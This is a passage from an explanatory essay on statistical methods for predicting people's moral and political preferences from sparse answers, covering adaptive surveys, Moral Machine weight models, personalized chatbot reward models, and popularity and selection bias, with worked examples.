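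The second factor probably captures the average answer to each question rather than a value. The model has no separate offset for each question, so it needs another way to represent, for example, that 90 percent of people favor background checks. That leaves about three dimensions of disagreement, still more than the one that Marble and Tyler found sufficient. The third and fourth factors describe believable groups of voters, such as religious conservatives who worry about the environment.

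Some questions stayed unpredictable even with all of a person's other answers. The average error on them was close to 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, about the same as random guessing on a yes/no question. Choosing carefully which questions to ask also improved predictions about crime and the economy very little. Zhang and colleagues advise asking a hard-to-predict question directly if the answer matters.

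In this version, everyone gets the same questions in the same order, because the formula for the variance doesn't include the answers. A second version treats answers as ordered categories, so the best next question depends on what the person has said so far. The question about repealing the health law still came first, but the one about approval of Obama could come anywhere from second to twentieth. After five questions, this version predicted almost as well as it did with the answers to all the other questions, so most of the remaining error was not due to asking too few questions.

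The question that reveals most about a person's factors may not be the one that best helps predict their other answers. *Knowing What to Ask* (Lewenberg, Bachrach and colleagues, 2017) compared these two ways of choosing questions, using 56 political statements and 1,500 Americans. Choosing the question that most reduced uncertainty about the remaining answers worked better than choosing the one that most reduced uncertainty about the factors. *VISTA* (2026) chooses questions about values in a similar way, and stops when the best remaining question would reveal only a small fraction of what the best first question did.

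Tailoring the questions to each person doesn't always help. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) reports tests on questions from the World Values Survey. Picking the most informative next question worked best with simulated people. With real people, it worked best in short questionnaires, but fixed lists of questions sometimes did better in longer ones.

### Informative questions can be unwelcome

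Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook, with more than 12,000 users and 33 questions about the company and its products. Some users got the questions in the method's order, some in random order, and some in an order chosen by a survey expert. The method's order reduced prediction errors fastest, but it also made users more likely to quit. After one question, the dropout rate was 3.6 percentage points higher than with random order, while with the expert's order it was 4.5 points lower than with random order.

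This may be because the most informative questions were also among the most controversial. Three of the first four questions in the method's order were among the five that people skipped most. If the same is true of moral questions, starting with abortion could lose the people whose answers are hardest to guess. Changing the order also changed some answers slightly, by up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

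People also answer some questions less consistently than others. Zhang and colleagues used the same noise variance for every question, which could easily make a close call between two kidney patients look more informative than it is. A question with a loading of 1 and a noise variance of 4 cuts the variance from 1 to only 0.8, so it is no better than a steadier question with a loading of 0.5.

People may also change their minds during the questionnaire. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* tested this with simulated people who chose between pairs of options by weighing their features. With five features, one of two active methods recovered well after a person's weights changed partway through. With ten features and a late change, both often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because their earlier questions were suited to weights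 the person no longer had. Active methods also lost their advantage when weights varied from one question to the next, or when people used if-then rules that the model couldn't represent.

These were simulations, and real people may not change so abruptly. Still, someone who has never thought about who should get a kidney might well settle on a view only after a dozen cases, so it would be sensible to start with a few practice questions and give the answers little weight.

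### Websites that recommend candidates

Voting advice applications already use predicted answers to political questions. These websites ask voters and candidates the same policy questions and recommend the candidates whose answers are closest to the voter's. *On the Quantification of Missing Value Impact on Voting Advice Applications* (Agathokleous, Tsapatsoulis and Katakis, 2013) points out that the site may recommend the wrong candidate when voters skip questions. Predicting the missing answers is one way to reduce this problem.

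Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein (2024), in *Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications*, tested a questionnaire that adapts to each person's answers, using data from the Swiss site Smartvote. Smartvote has a full questionnaire of 75 questions and a short version of 31 that its researchers chose by hand. Bachmann and colleagues placed each person on two dimensions, predicted that person's missing answers, and chose each new question to reduce uncertainty about the rest. They counted how many of the 32 candidates recommended to each person would also have been recommended if the person had answered all 75 questions.

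| Questions asked | How the site chose them | Unasked questions | Candidates also on the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Short version | Ignored | about 40% |
| 31 | Short version | Predicted | 47% |
| 9 | Adaptive | Predicted | about 40% |
| 31 | Adaptive | Predicted | 74% |

Predicting the missing answers helped even without changing the questions, and adaptive questions helped much more. But the 290 "voters" in this test were candidates held out from the model's training data. Since politicians' opinions are more strongly correlated with one another than the public's are, the method would probably do worse for ordinary voters. It might still beat the short version, which would also do worse.

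Voters may also not realize that, after they answer nine questions, 66 of the 75 answers behind their recommendation are predictions. They might be happy with that as a rough guide, but the site should tell them and let them correct any predicted answer they disagree with.

On these sites, candidates fill in the questionnaire before voters do, an advantage that most moral surveys lack. Without such a group, a survey starts with no answers, so every person and every question is new. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* (2025) addresses this by starting the survey with simulated answers from a language model. Any mistakes in the simulated answers would affect which questions the first real respondents get, so it would be wise to replace those answers with real ones as soon as possible.

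### Why films are an easier case

Poor early recommendations do little harm on a film site. A bad one wastes someone's evening, and their rating then helps to correct the model. The site also needs to find only a few films that a person will like. As Lewenberg and colleagues note, it doesn't have to predict which of two disliked films the person would dislike more. Someone predicting a person's values may need to predict every answer correctly, including the unusual ones.

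Some moral questions are painful to answer. A survey could ask parents whether they would want doctors to stop treating a dying child, but the parents who know most about this may be the ones the question would hurt most. Gentler questions, such as how much length of life matters compared with comfort, can partly replace the painful one. But they can't reveal a view specific to the painful question, however many of them a person answers.

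Other moral questions may never come up in a person's life. If a model wrongly predicts that Dana would approve of selling kidneys, she may never do or say anything that exposes the mistake. Film sites get corrections as people watch films, but a survey researcher would have to seek them out.

Pilászy and Tikk's finding may not carry over to questions that are new to everyone, as questions about cultured meat were not long ago. The first ten people to rate a film have normally watched it, but the first ten people to answer a question about a new technology may not have thought about it at all. Their answers could still predict other people's first reactions, but collecting ten considered answers could cost more than collecting a thousand quick ones.

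### When to ask instead

If a prediction is uncertain and the person is available, asking them is often better. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) notes that asking takes respondents' effort, interviewers' time and payments for taking part, and proposes choosing which people to ask as well as which questions. A rough calculation can show whether a single answer is worth asking for.

Suppose acting on a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to ask. If asking always gave the right answer, it would be worthwhile whenever the prediction had more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. But on the hard kidney pairs, people went against their own usual choice about 13 percent of the time. If asking once leaves that much chance of error, the threshold rises to 23 percent. The best methods in the graph study were wrong about 43 percent of the time on opinion polls, so by this standard it would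 be better to ask most of those questions.

What to do about an uncertain prediction also depends on why it is uncertain. If the model has little data on the person, asking them almost any informative question will help. If it has little data on the question, other people's answers to it will help. If it has plenty of data on both and the prediction is still uncertain, the remaining options are to ask the person that exact question or to accept that they may have no settled answer.

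This approach depends on the model's probabilities being right, but a model can give a wrong answer a high probability, as it could for Ana and Ben. Researchers can catch such mistakes by asking some people questions whose answers the model already predicts with high probability. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing 5 percent of questions at random didn't improve their predictions, but they had already learned the question factors from tens of thousands of people. They recommend asking some random questions when those factors are uncertain, and the factors would be uncertain for almost any new moral question.

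## Learning how much each consideration weighs with each person

Answers to a new question are hard to predict because its column in the table is empty. Another approach is to describe every case by the same short list of features, such as how many years of life a patient would gain from a kidney, and estimate how much weight each person gives each feature. The analyst can then use those weights to predict a person's answer in any case that the features can describe, including one that nobody has seen.

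Over and Greenberg's regressions worked this way, with principles such as dishonesty as the features. Over and Greenberg could estimate each person's weights separately because everyone rated about 130 scenarios. When people answer only a dozen questions, a model has to estimate each person's weights partly from other people's answers.

### Two people and two patients

When someone chooses between two options, the usual rule is:

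probability of choosing A over B = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Here d₁ is the amount of the first feature in A minus the amount in B, and w₁ is the weight the person gives that feature. The function σ turns the total into a probability, as it does in item response theory.

Suppose Maya and Omar each have to choose which of two patients gets a kidney. Patient A would gain 20 years of life and has waited 2 years. Patient B would gain 10 years and has waited 6. Patient A would therefore gain 10 more years than Patient B but has waited 4 fewer years. Maya's weights are 0.2 per year gained and 0.25 per year waited, and Omar's are 0.05 and 0.4.

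Maya: (0.2 × 10) − (0.25 × 4) = 1.0, a 73 percent chance of choosing A

Omar: (0.05 × 10) − (0.4 × 4) = −1.1, a 25 percent chance of choosing A

In a new pair, patient C would gain 15 years and has waited 3, while patient D would gain 12 and has waited 8. Maya's total is −0.65 and Omar's is −1.85, so their chances of choosing C are 34 and 14 percent. The model predicts that both will probably choose D, although neither has seen these patients before.

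The ratio of the weights shows how a person trades one feature against the other. For Maya, an extra year of waiting counts the same as 1.25 extra years of life, and for Omar it counts the same as 8. The overall size of the weights shows how consistently the person chooses. If both of Maya's weights doubled, her trade-off would stay the same, but her chance of choosing A would rise from 73 to 88 percent. Small weights could therefore belong to someone who cares little about these features or to someone who cares but answers erratically.

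### Thirteen choices about a car

The best-known data for such models come from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a child and two adults. Each session has 13 dilemmas, and the characters are of twenty kinds, including pregnant women, doctors and cats. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) found that people most strongly favored saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

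It is hard to learn one person's weights from only thirteen answers. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) makes this easier in two ways. First, it describes the characters and their situation by 18 shared features, such as being old, female or a doctor, so a person's choice about an old man also helps predict their choices about old women. Second, it assumes that each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution around a group average. The model estimates that average, how much people vary on each weight, and which weights tend to go together. It is called a hierarchical model because it estimates the group and its members at the same time.

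With few answers, a person's estimated weights stay near the group average, the same shrinkage as before. The model can also use correlations between weights. Kim and colleagues expect a high weight on infants to go with a high weight on pregnant women. Suppose the two weights correlate at 0.8 across people and each has a standard deviation of 1. If someone's answers show that their weight on infants is 1 above average, the model raises its estimate of their weight on pregnancy by 0.8, even if they have never judged a case with a pregnant woman. The variance of the pregnancy weight falls from 1 to 0.36 (1 − 0.8²). The model will be wrong about someone who cares about infants but not about pregnancy until they judge a case that separates the two.

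Kim and colleagues tested this by fitting the model to each person's first eight answers and predicting the other five. They compared it with three simpler models. One gave everyone the same weights on characters, another gave everyone the same weights on features, and the third estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone. The hierarchical model beat all three, and it kept improving as the number of respondents rose from 4 to 128. The third model didn't improve with more respondents.

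So people with only eight answers benefit from the group. But 128 respondents are a tiny fraction of the millions who visited the site. With data from millions, a model could estimate the average weights almost perfectly, and it is less clear how much eight answers from one person would then add.

How long people take to answer could provide more information. Among 1,727 American visitors, people tended to answer faster when the fitted model predicted their choice with more certainty. Kim and colleagues suggest treating a fast answer as a sign that the person saw a big difference between the two options.

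### From weights to votes

If a model can predict how each person would choose in a new dilemma, its predictions can be counted as votes. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) did this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors. They estimated weights for each visitor, averaged them, and had the system choose the outcome that scored highest on the average weights. A car could apply the average weights in a split second, whereas polling a million models would take too long.

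The shortcut agreed with a simulated vote among the individual models in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 percent of those with ten. But the shortcut's choice and the vote's outcome are both predictions, so they could agree just as often even if the models were wrong about every visitor.

Averaging weights also gives more influence to people with large weights. Suppose two people each have a total of −1 for option A, so they would probably choose B, and a third has a total of 3. The average is 0.33, so the system chooses A, although two of the three lean toward B. Large weights partly reflect consistent answers, so someone who answers consistently has more influence than someone who finds the choice hard. The high agreement suggests that this rarely changed the result here, but it could matter more in a small group.

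Each visitor made about 14 choices, which Noothigattu and colleagues say may be too few. In their simulations with ten features, 30 choices per voter led to the right group winner 84.3 percent of the time, and 100 choices did so 92.4 percent of the time. Some of the same researchers later worked with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom compared up to 100 pairs of options. The models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. These people knew the subject well and had a stake in the outcome, so the number of answers may not be the only reason for the high accuracy.

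The Moral Machine began as a way to describe people's preferences. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that some of its creators then proposed using the data to automate decisions. This use requires a further argument, because predicting a vote accurately doesn't show that the vote is right.

### What adding up weights leaves out

*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) examined how much a model loses by assuming that people simply add up features. It compared additive models with a neural network, which can learn any combination of features, on about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. None of the models used information about who was answering.

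| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% | 0.616 |
| One weight for people, one for animals | 63.0% | 0.702 |
| A separate weight for each kind of character | 73.2% | 0.780 |
| The same, plus weights for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% | 0.826 |
| The same, plus six types of dilemma | 77.1% | – |
| Neural network | 77.4% | 0.845 |

The best model without dilemma types was only 1.1 points less accurate than the network, but on some dilemmas it was badly wrong. In one, the car was heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and could swerve into a cat crossing legally. The additive model predicted that 41 percent of people would save the woman, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing outweighed the difference between a woman and a cat. In fact, 78 percent saved her. When the choice was between a man and a boy, the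 model predicted that 42 percent would save the man, but only 11 percent did.

Many people apparently first notice what kind of choice they face. When it is between humans and animals, they mostly ignore the traffic signal. Agrawal and colleagues nearly closed the gap in accuracy by adding a term for each of six such types, including old against young and more lives against fewer. Some exceptions remained. For example, people were much less keen to save the humans when all of them were criminals.

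The network outperformed the additive models only when it had more than about 100,000 decisions to learn from, so nobody could fit such a network to a single person's answers. A practical compromise is to use the crowd's data to find which combinations of features matter, and then estimate each person's weights for both the original features and those combinations.

### When the rule changes from case to case

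Kidney allocation is a more realistic use for these models than runaway cars, because hospitals have to decide which patients get kidneys. Noothigattu and colleagues describe an early example by Freedman and colleagues, who asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of patient. Freedman's team turned the answers into a weight for each type, which a kidney exchange could use to break ties between equally good sets of matches. Noothigattu and colleagues object to this use of the weights, because people who choose a young patient over an old one 90 percent of the time don't necessarily think the young patient's treatment is worth nine times as much.

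A more basic worry is that people may not have fixed weights. Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty people about who should receive a kidney. Participants disagreed about how much each feature mattered and decided in different ways, often using shortcuts to simplify the choice. Some changed their opinions, and some weren't confident in their answers, for example because they wanted more information about the patients. Twenty interviews can't show how common these patterns are, but they help explain why repeated kidney choices vary.

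A weighted sum can fail to fit a person's choices even when they follow a shortcut perfectly. Suppose Omar's rule is to choose the patient who would gain at least 10 more years of life than the other and, if neither would, the one who has waited longer. In one pair, A would gain 10 more years than B but has waited 8 years less, and Omar chooses A. A weighted sum fits that choice only if a year of life weighs more than 0.8 times as much as a year of waiting. In another pair, A would gain 5 more years but has waited 2 years less, and Omar chooses B. That choice fits only if a year of life weighs less than 0.4 times as much as a year of waiting. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. Fitting the model would produce small weights that make both choices look uncertain, so Omar would appear to answer at random.

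If Omar instead changes his rule halfway through, no single rule will fit his answers either, and asking him more questions will only lead the model to average the two rules. Repeating some early pairs later can help distinguish these cases. If his answers stay the same but the model fits badly, the model is probably using the wrong kind of rule.

### Scoring a chatbot's answers as one person would

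The largest current use of personal weights is in training chatbots. Companies ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The chance that someone prefers one answer to another is again σ of a difference, here the difference between the two answers' scores. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for everybody, while a personalized reward model scores it as a particular person would.

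Most personalized reward models share a low-rank form:

score for person *u* = wᵤ₁ × φ₁(question, answer) + wᵤ₂ × φ₂(question, answer) + …

Each φ is a shared reward function that a neural network calculates from the text, and each w is the person's weight on one of these functions. The network learns the functions from everyone's choices, much as matrix factorization learns item factors, whereas researchers chose the features in the Moral Machine models. But unlike matrix factorization, the network can calculate the values for a newly written answer immediately from its text, and only a new person's weights still have to be learned.

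LoRe (Bose and colleagues, 2025) and reward factorization (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) both use this form. They learn the shared functions from many users and then fit a small set of weights for each new user. Variational preference learning, or VPL (Poddar and colleagues, 2024), instead uses a network to summarize a person's past choices as a short list of numbers, with a measure of uncertainty. The reward model takes that list as an extra input, so VPL doesn't need to fit weights for each new user.

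### How much personal weights add

Researchers often test these methods on PRISM, a dataset for which Kirk and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with various chatbots, focusing on values and controversial subjects. Participants had up to six conversations each and rated the answers from 1 to 100. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) used data from 1,287 of these participants and from 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly.

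| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| One shared model, fitted to these data | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 68.3 |
| VPL | 64.3 | 67.6 |
| Meta reward modeling | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| Meta reward modeling, newer base model | 65.3 | 69.6 |

Cai and colleagues' own method, meta reward modeling, searches for starting weights that will give good predictions for a person after a single small adjustment based on a few of that person's choices. Their main result on PRISM is 65.3 percent, 0.9 points above the shared model, but that version starts from a newer base model than most of the methods it is compared with. With the older base model, the gain is 0.5 points. Both gains are much smaller than the 4.9 points added by fitting a shared model to PRISM in the first place.

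The number of examples per person probably explains much of the difference between the two datasets. On PRISM, each method had about three conversations per person to learn from, and LoRe did worse than ignoring individual differences. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe had 100 choices from each person in the training group and 50 from each newcomer, and it did slightly better than the shared model. Using more than two shared functions in Cai and colleagues' method made no noticeable difference. This may mean that people's preferences are simple, or only that there were too few choices to estimate more weights.

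Cai and colleagues also found that, for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst, their method was right only about 38 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Luck could account for much of this. If the method had a 65 percent chance of being right on every test pair, and each user had ten pairs, the worst-scoring tenth of users would still average about 37 percent. Testing those users again on new choices would show whether they really are harder to predict.

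Another approach describes the person in words. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, had a language model guess why someone preferred each answer. They kept the guesses that helped to predict some held-back choices and had the model write a short persona from them. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the method predicted choices better with five examples per person than the same language model did with no information about the person. Each further example, up to 15, added about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

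A shared reward model fitted to the data still did better than the earlier personalized methods. On a harder selection of PRISM choices, with a medium-sized base model, it was right 64.3 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for VPL. Adding personas didn't improve it. The comparison somewhat favors the shared model, because it could also learn from conversations that Ryan and colleagues had filtered out for the other methods.

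*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain, 25.8 points of accuracy with 50 examples on a dataset called RPR. The method combines several scoring functions and adjusts how much each one counts. Without training penalties that pushed the functions to differ, the gain was only 9.6 points. The preferences in RPR probably depart much further from the average than those of PRISM's users, since otherwise there would be little room for such an improvement.

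### Knowing what the person wants

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is meant to isolate the personal part of a preference. It started with 2,830 people's questions and a list of what each person wanted from an answer. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the person's criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters thought both kinds of answer were good in general, but gave the first kind nearly 5 out of 5 for meeting the person's criteria and the second about 1.5.

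With no information about the person, the best reward model, again Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what one person wants and what nearly everyone wants. Differences in quality may also have helped. In the society and culture category, raters scored the right answers at 4.97 for helpfulness and the wrong ones at 4.30.

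When Gemini was given the person's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 98 and 99 percent. So finding out what someone wants seems to be harder than judging whether an answer provides it. But the accuracy was this high partly because the same model had written the answers to meet or avoid those criteria.

A person's past questions were a poor substitute for their criteria. Adding the raw history made general reward models less accurate. Having another model turn the history into a list of likely criteria restored the lost accuracy and often improved on using no history. VPL, trained on Chatbot Arena and given a profile of the person, reached 63 to 71 percent accuracy, still below Gemini without a profile.

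More accurate reward models also didn't reliably lead to better chatbot answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select a small chatbot's answers and then to train the chatbot. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. With only six models, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

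### Why users need to differ

A model can learn the shared functions from other people's choices only if those people weigh the functions differently. Suppose one function scores frankness, another scores warmth, and every user gives them equal weight. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two scores. If the model rates an answer one point too high on frankness and one point too low on warmth, it will still predict every choice correctly, but a newcomer who wants frankness and doesn't care about warmth will get bad recommendations. Even a million more users with equal weights wouldn't help, but a few who care more about one quality than the other would. Their choices would help separate the two functions, just as the right question would separate the motives of Ana and Ben, the vegetarians.

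In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) proves a version of this. Kang measures regret, the total amount by which the recommended answers fall short of each user's best ones. If users' weights vary along every direction that could change which answer is best for someone, the total regret of a simple method that always acts on its current best estimate stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Otherwise, the regret of every method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Users' weights don't have to vary in ways that never change the best answer.

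When data is collected in advance, the same condition means that each halving of the acceptable error requires only about as many extra comparisons as the previous halving.

Kang's proof assumes that the low-rank form is correct and that each user's best answer is clearly better than the runner-up. The second assumption excludes close calls, which are common in moral questions, as in the hard kidney pairs. The result is therefore most useful as a warning about whom to recruit. If a company learned its shared functions from people with similar priorities, more data from similar people might never reveal the functions it missed. Kang presents the result partly as a possible explanation for why some studies find that personalization helps and others find that a shared model does as well or better. None of those studies was designed to test that explanation, and having too few examples per person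 would also account for many of the failures.

### Values or style?

Suppose Dana asks a chatbot about assisted dying and gets two answers. One is long and sympathetic and leans toward allowing it, while the other is short and dry and leans against it. She picks the first. She may agree with it, or she may only like its tone or think that a longer answer took more care. Ryan and colleagues distinguish between content (what a chatbot says) and presentation (how it says it), and they note that a choice between two answers doesn't reveal whether content or presentation mattered.

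The personas derived from Chatbot Arena mostly describe tastes in presentation and general quality. The largest of their overlapping themes were analytical depth (93 personas), structured information (82), curious learners (79), and accuracy and precision (73). Sixty personas mentioned balanced perspectives, which might reflect a value, but only eight mentioned social or environmental concerns. Many of the site's users were presumably asking for help with code or homework, which would reveal little about their values.

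The components that Wang and colleagues examined also had little to do with values. In one test, on Reddit discussions, the components matched four subject areas: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. This isn't surprising, because the part of the model that weights the components receives only the question as input. It can use the question's subject, but it has no information about whether a person values frankness or warmth.

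Someone's preferences may also depend on the situation. Dana might want short answers at work and long ones when she is worried about her mother's health. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate lasting traits from the circumstances of one conversation, and report the clearest improvements when the new conversation is unlike the earlier ones. Lasting traits needn't be values, though. The paper's example of a lasting trait is a preference for concise, direct answers.

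PRISM should be a better source of information about values, since its conversations were often about them and participants also wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. Ryan and colleagues had a language model judge whether each persona matched its own user's statement. With the largest model they used, 56 percent did. When they paired personas with random users, 46 to 47 percent still matched. So the personas contain some information about the individual, but most of their content would suit a stranger almost as well, and the statements could be about style as well as values.

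To separate the two, researchers could write four answers about assisted dying, presenting each of two views in a warm, detailed version and a brief, dry one, and have people choose between them in pairs. If Dana keeps choosing the warm version whichever view it takes, a model fitted to her choices has learned her taste in prose. If she keeps choosing the same view in either style, the model may have learned something that would also predict her answers to a survey about end-of-life care, which researchers could check by giving her the survey.

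## Popularity bias and the pull toward the majority

When a model learns about one person from many others, its mistakes tend to make that person look more like everyone else. Recommender researchers use "popularity bias" for several such problems. Popular items get more data than obscure ones, people choose which items to rate, and shrinkage moves people with unusual tastes toward the average. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

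A question about values can be popular without having a popular answer. Hundreds of thousands of people may answer a survey question about abortion and still be evenly divided, and the extra data improves predictions for both sides. Selective answering and shrinkage are more worrying than a question's popularity because they can hide a minority's view.

### Why obscure films stay obscure

Suppose everyone who rates a certain film gives it 1.5 stars more than they give the average film. The penalty in matrix factorization pulls the film's offset (its estimated difference from the average) toward zero, especially when it has few ratings. With a penalty strength (λ) of 5, the offset is 1.5 × *n*/(*n* + 5), where *n* is the number of ratings. With three ratings the offset is 0.56, and with 1,000 it is 1.49. The film with three ratings would rank below a well-known film that people rate only 1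 star above average. The penalty is sensible, since three enthusiastic ratings could come from the director's friends, but it also underrates some little-known films that really are that good.

Popularity is also partly luck. In an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006, more than 14,000 people could listen to and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some saw only the songs. The researchers divided the rest into eight groups and showed each person how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The counts made hits bigger, and different songs became hits in different groups. Songs that people liked without seeing the counts rarely did badly, but most songs' success was hard to predict. A model trained on one group's downloads would have had plenty of data on whichever songs got lucky early, and a recommender that promotes those songs can widen their lead.

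### Shrinkage and unusual people

Penalties also pull estimates of people toward the average. Suppose Dana cares more about animals than roughly 98 percent of people do, so her factor is 2 on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If each question she answers has a loading of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the model's estimate of her factor will average 1 after one answer, 1.6 after four, and 1.8 after nine.

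Shrinkage still helps most people. After one answer, it cuts the average squared error of the estimates from 1 to 0.5. For someone whose true factor is θ, the expected squared error with shrinkage is (θ² + 1)/4, which is 0.25 for an average person and 1.25 for Dana. Shrinkage increases the expected error for anyone more than 1.73 standard deviations from the average, which is about 8 percent of people. A score averaged over everyone hides this because it shows only the overall improvement.

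This calculation assumes that people's factors follow a bell-shaped curve. If people form two camps, at −2 and 2, the model assigns every newcomer the average, which is a position nobody holds.

Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, studied how recommender systems affect people with niche tastes. They used data from 6,040 MovieLens users and defined popular films as the fifth with the most ratings. Niche users were the fifth of users whose ratings included the smallest share of popular films. Several standard methods, including nearest neighbors and factorization, each recommended ten films to every user. In every group, the recommended films were more popular than the ones people had rated, and the relative increase was largest for niche users.

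That measure would show a larger increase for niche users even if everyone got the same ten films, because it divides by the popularity of the films each group had already rated. But people with niche tastes would complain about getting the same films as everyone else. The niche users had rated more films than other people, so a lack of data on them probably doesn't explain the result. The films they liked had fewer ratings, and more ratings from the same users would only partly fix that.

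The equivalent for values might be someone who has answered hundreds of questions but cares most about issues, such as the suffering of wild animals, that come up in surveys few people take.

### Songs people choose to rate

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues tested whether the ratings people choose to give are a fair sample. They recruited 5,400 users of Yahoo's internet radio service who had already rated songs while listening. Each person then rated ten more songs picked at random from a set of 1,000.

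Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for the random songs. When someone had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings mostly agreed, so people hadn't simply become stricter. Using both sets, Marlin and colleagues estimated a 22.5 percent chance that the service had a person's rating for a song they would give five stars, and a 1.4 percent chance for a song they would give one. Some of this gap arose because the service played songs that suited each listener's earlier ratings.

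About 65 percent of the users said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Nearly 94 percent said they very often rate songs they love, compared with 78 percent for songs they hate and 37 percent for songs they feel neutral about. If people treat moral questions the same way, people with strong views will answer more often than people with mild ones, which would make a society look more divided than it is. Fear of disapproval would instead hide unpopular views, however strongly people hold them.

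A model that ignored the selection and treated the chosen ratings as a fair sample was off by 1.21 stars on the random songs, while one that used the estimated chances was off by 0.71. A more complex version of the first model fitted the chosen songs better but did slightly worse on the random ones. A researcher who tested only on songs people had chosen to rate would have thought the model was improving.

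### Weighting the answers

Suppose 1,000 people are evenly split on a ban on hen cages. In a survey, 80 percent of supporters answer but only 20 percent of opponents do. The survey gets 400 "yes" answers and 100 "no" answers, so support appears to be 80 percent.

If we know those chances, we can correct the result by weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance of being given. Each "yes" counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and each "no" as 1/0.2 = 5:

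(400 × 1.25) / (400 × 1.25 + 100 × 5) = 500/1,000 = 50 percent

Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. Each opponent who answers stands in for four who didn't, so if those 100 people aren't typical of opponents, the correction magnifies the error.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied the method to recommender systems. They filled in every cell of a table of film ratings, then made two flawed copies to serve as predictions. One copy changed some one-star ratings to five stars. The other changed the same number of four-star ratings to five, a much smaller mistake. The true mean absolute errors were 0.102 and 0.026. They then revealed only 5 percent of the ratings, mostly high ones, as on a real film site. Judged on these alone, the worse copy looked far better (0.011 against 0.173), because most of its mistakes were about films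 that people disliked and hadn't rated. Weighting the revealed ratings recovered the true errors almost exactly.

The same weights can improve the model itself. When fitting the matrix factorization, Schnabel and colleagues divide each squared error by the chance of seeing that rating, so a rare low rating counts for more. On the Yahoo songs, this cut the mean squared error for randomly chosen songs from 1.891 to 0.989. On ratings of coats in a simulated online shop, it cut the error from 1.202 to 1.093.

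The weights have to come from somewhere, though. For the survey about hens, the chance that a supporter answers is:

(supporters' share of the answers × share of people who answer) / supporters' share of everyone = (0.8 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8

The survey supplies the first two numbers, but the third is what it was meant to measure. For the songs, Schnabel and colleagues got the equivalent number from a small part of the random ratings. For the coats, they estimated the chances from recorded traits, such as the shopper's age group and the type of coat. That works only if opinion doesn't affect the chance of answering among people with the same recorded traits. The smaller gain on coats may partly reflect this weaker method, although the datasets also differed in other ways.

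### Why the chances are rarely known for moral questions

Researchers can ask people to rate random songs or answer random moral questions, but they can't make anyone reveal their view on the age of consent. The people who refuse may be the ones whose answers would correct the estimate of people's views.

In the hen survey, 500 people didn't answer. True support could be anywhere from 40 percent, if all of them were opponents, to 90 percent, if all were supporters. The 500 answers received can't narrow that range. An analyst who wrongly believed that 40 percent of opponents had answered would weight each "no" by 2.5 and conclude that support was 67 percent. And if some kinds of people never answer, no weight can represent them, because their chance of answering is zero.

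More privacy can help. In one version of randomized response, each person secretly flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 75 percent say "yes", true support is about 50 percent, since about half of all people said "yes" because of the coin and half of the others said it sincerely. No single "yes" reveals what that person thinks, but the researchers learn the third number in the formula. This only works if people trust the method and follow the instructions, and it reveals little about any particular person. The researchers could use it to correct the average, but would still have to predict the silent people's answers from those of people who were willing to speak.

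### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given one person's data and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Hundreds of facts about someone might seem enough to keep a twin from being pulled toward the average.

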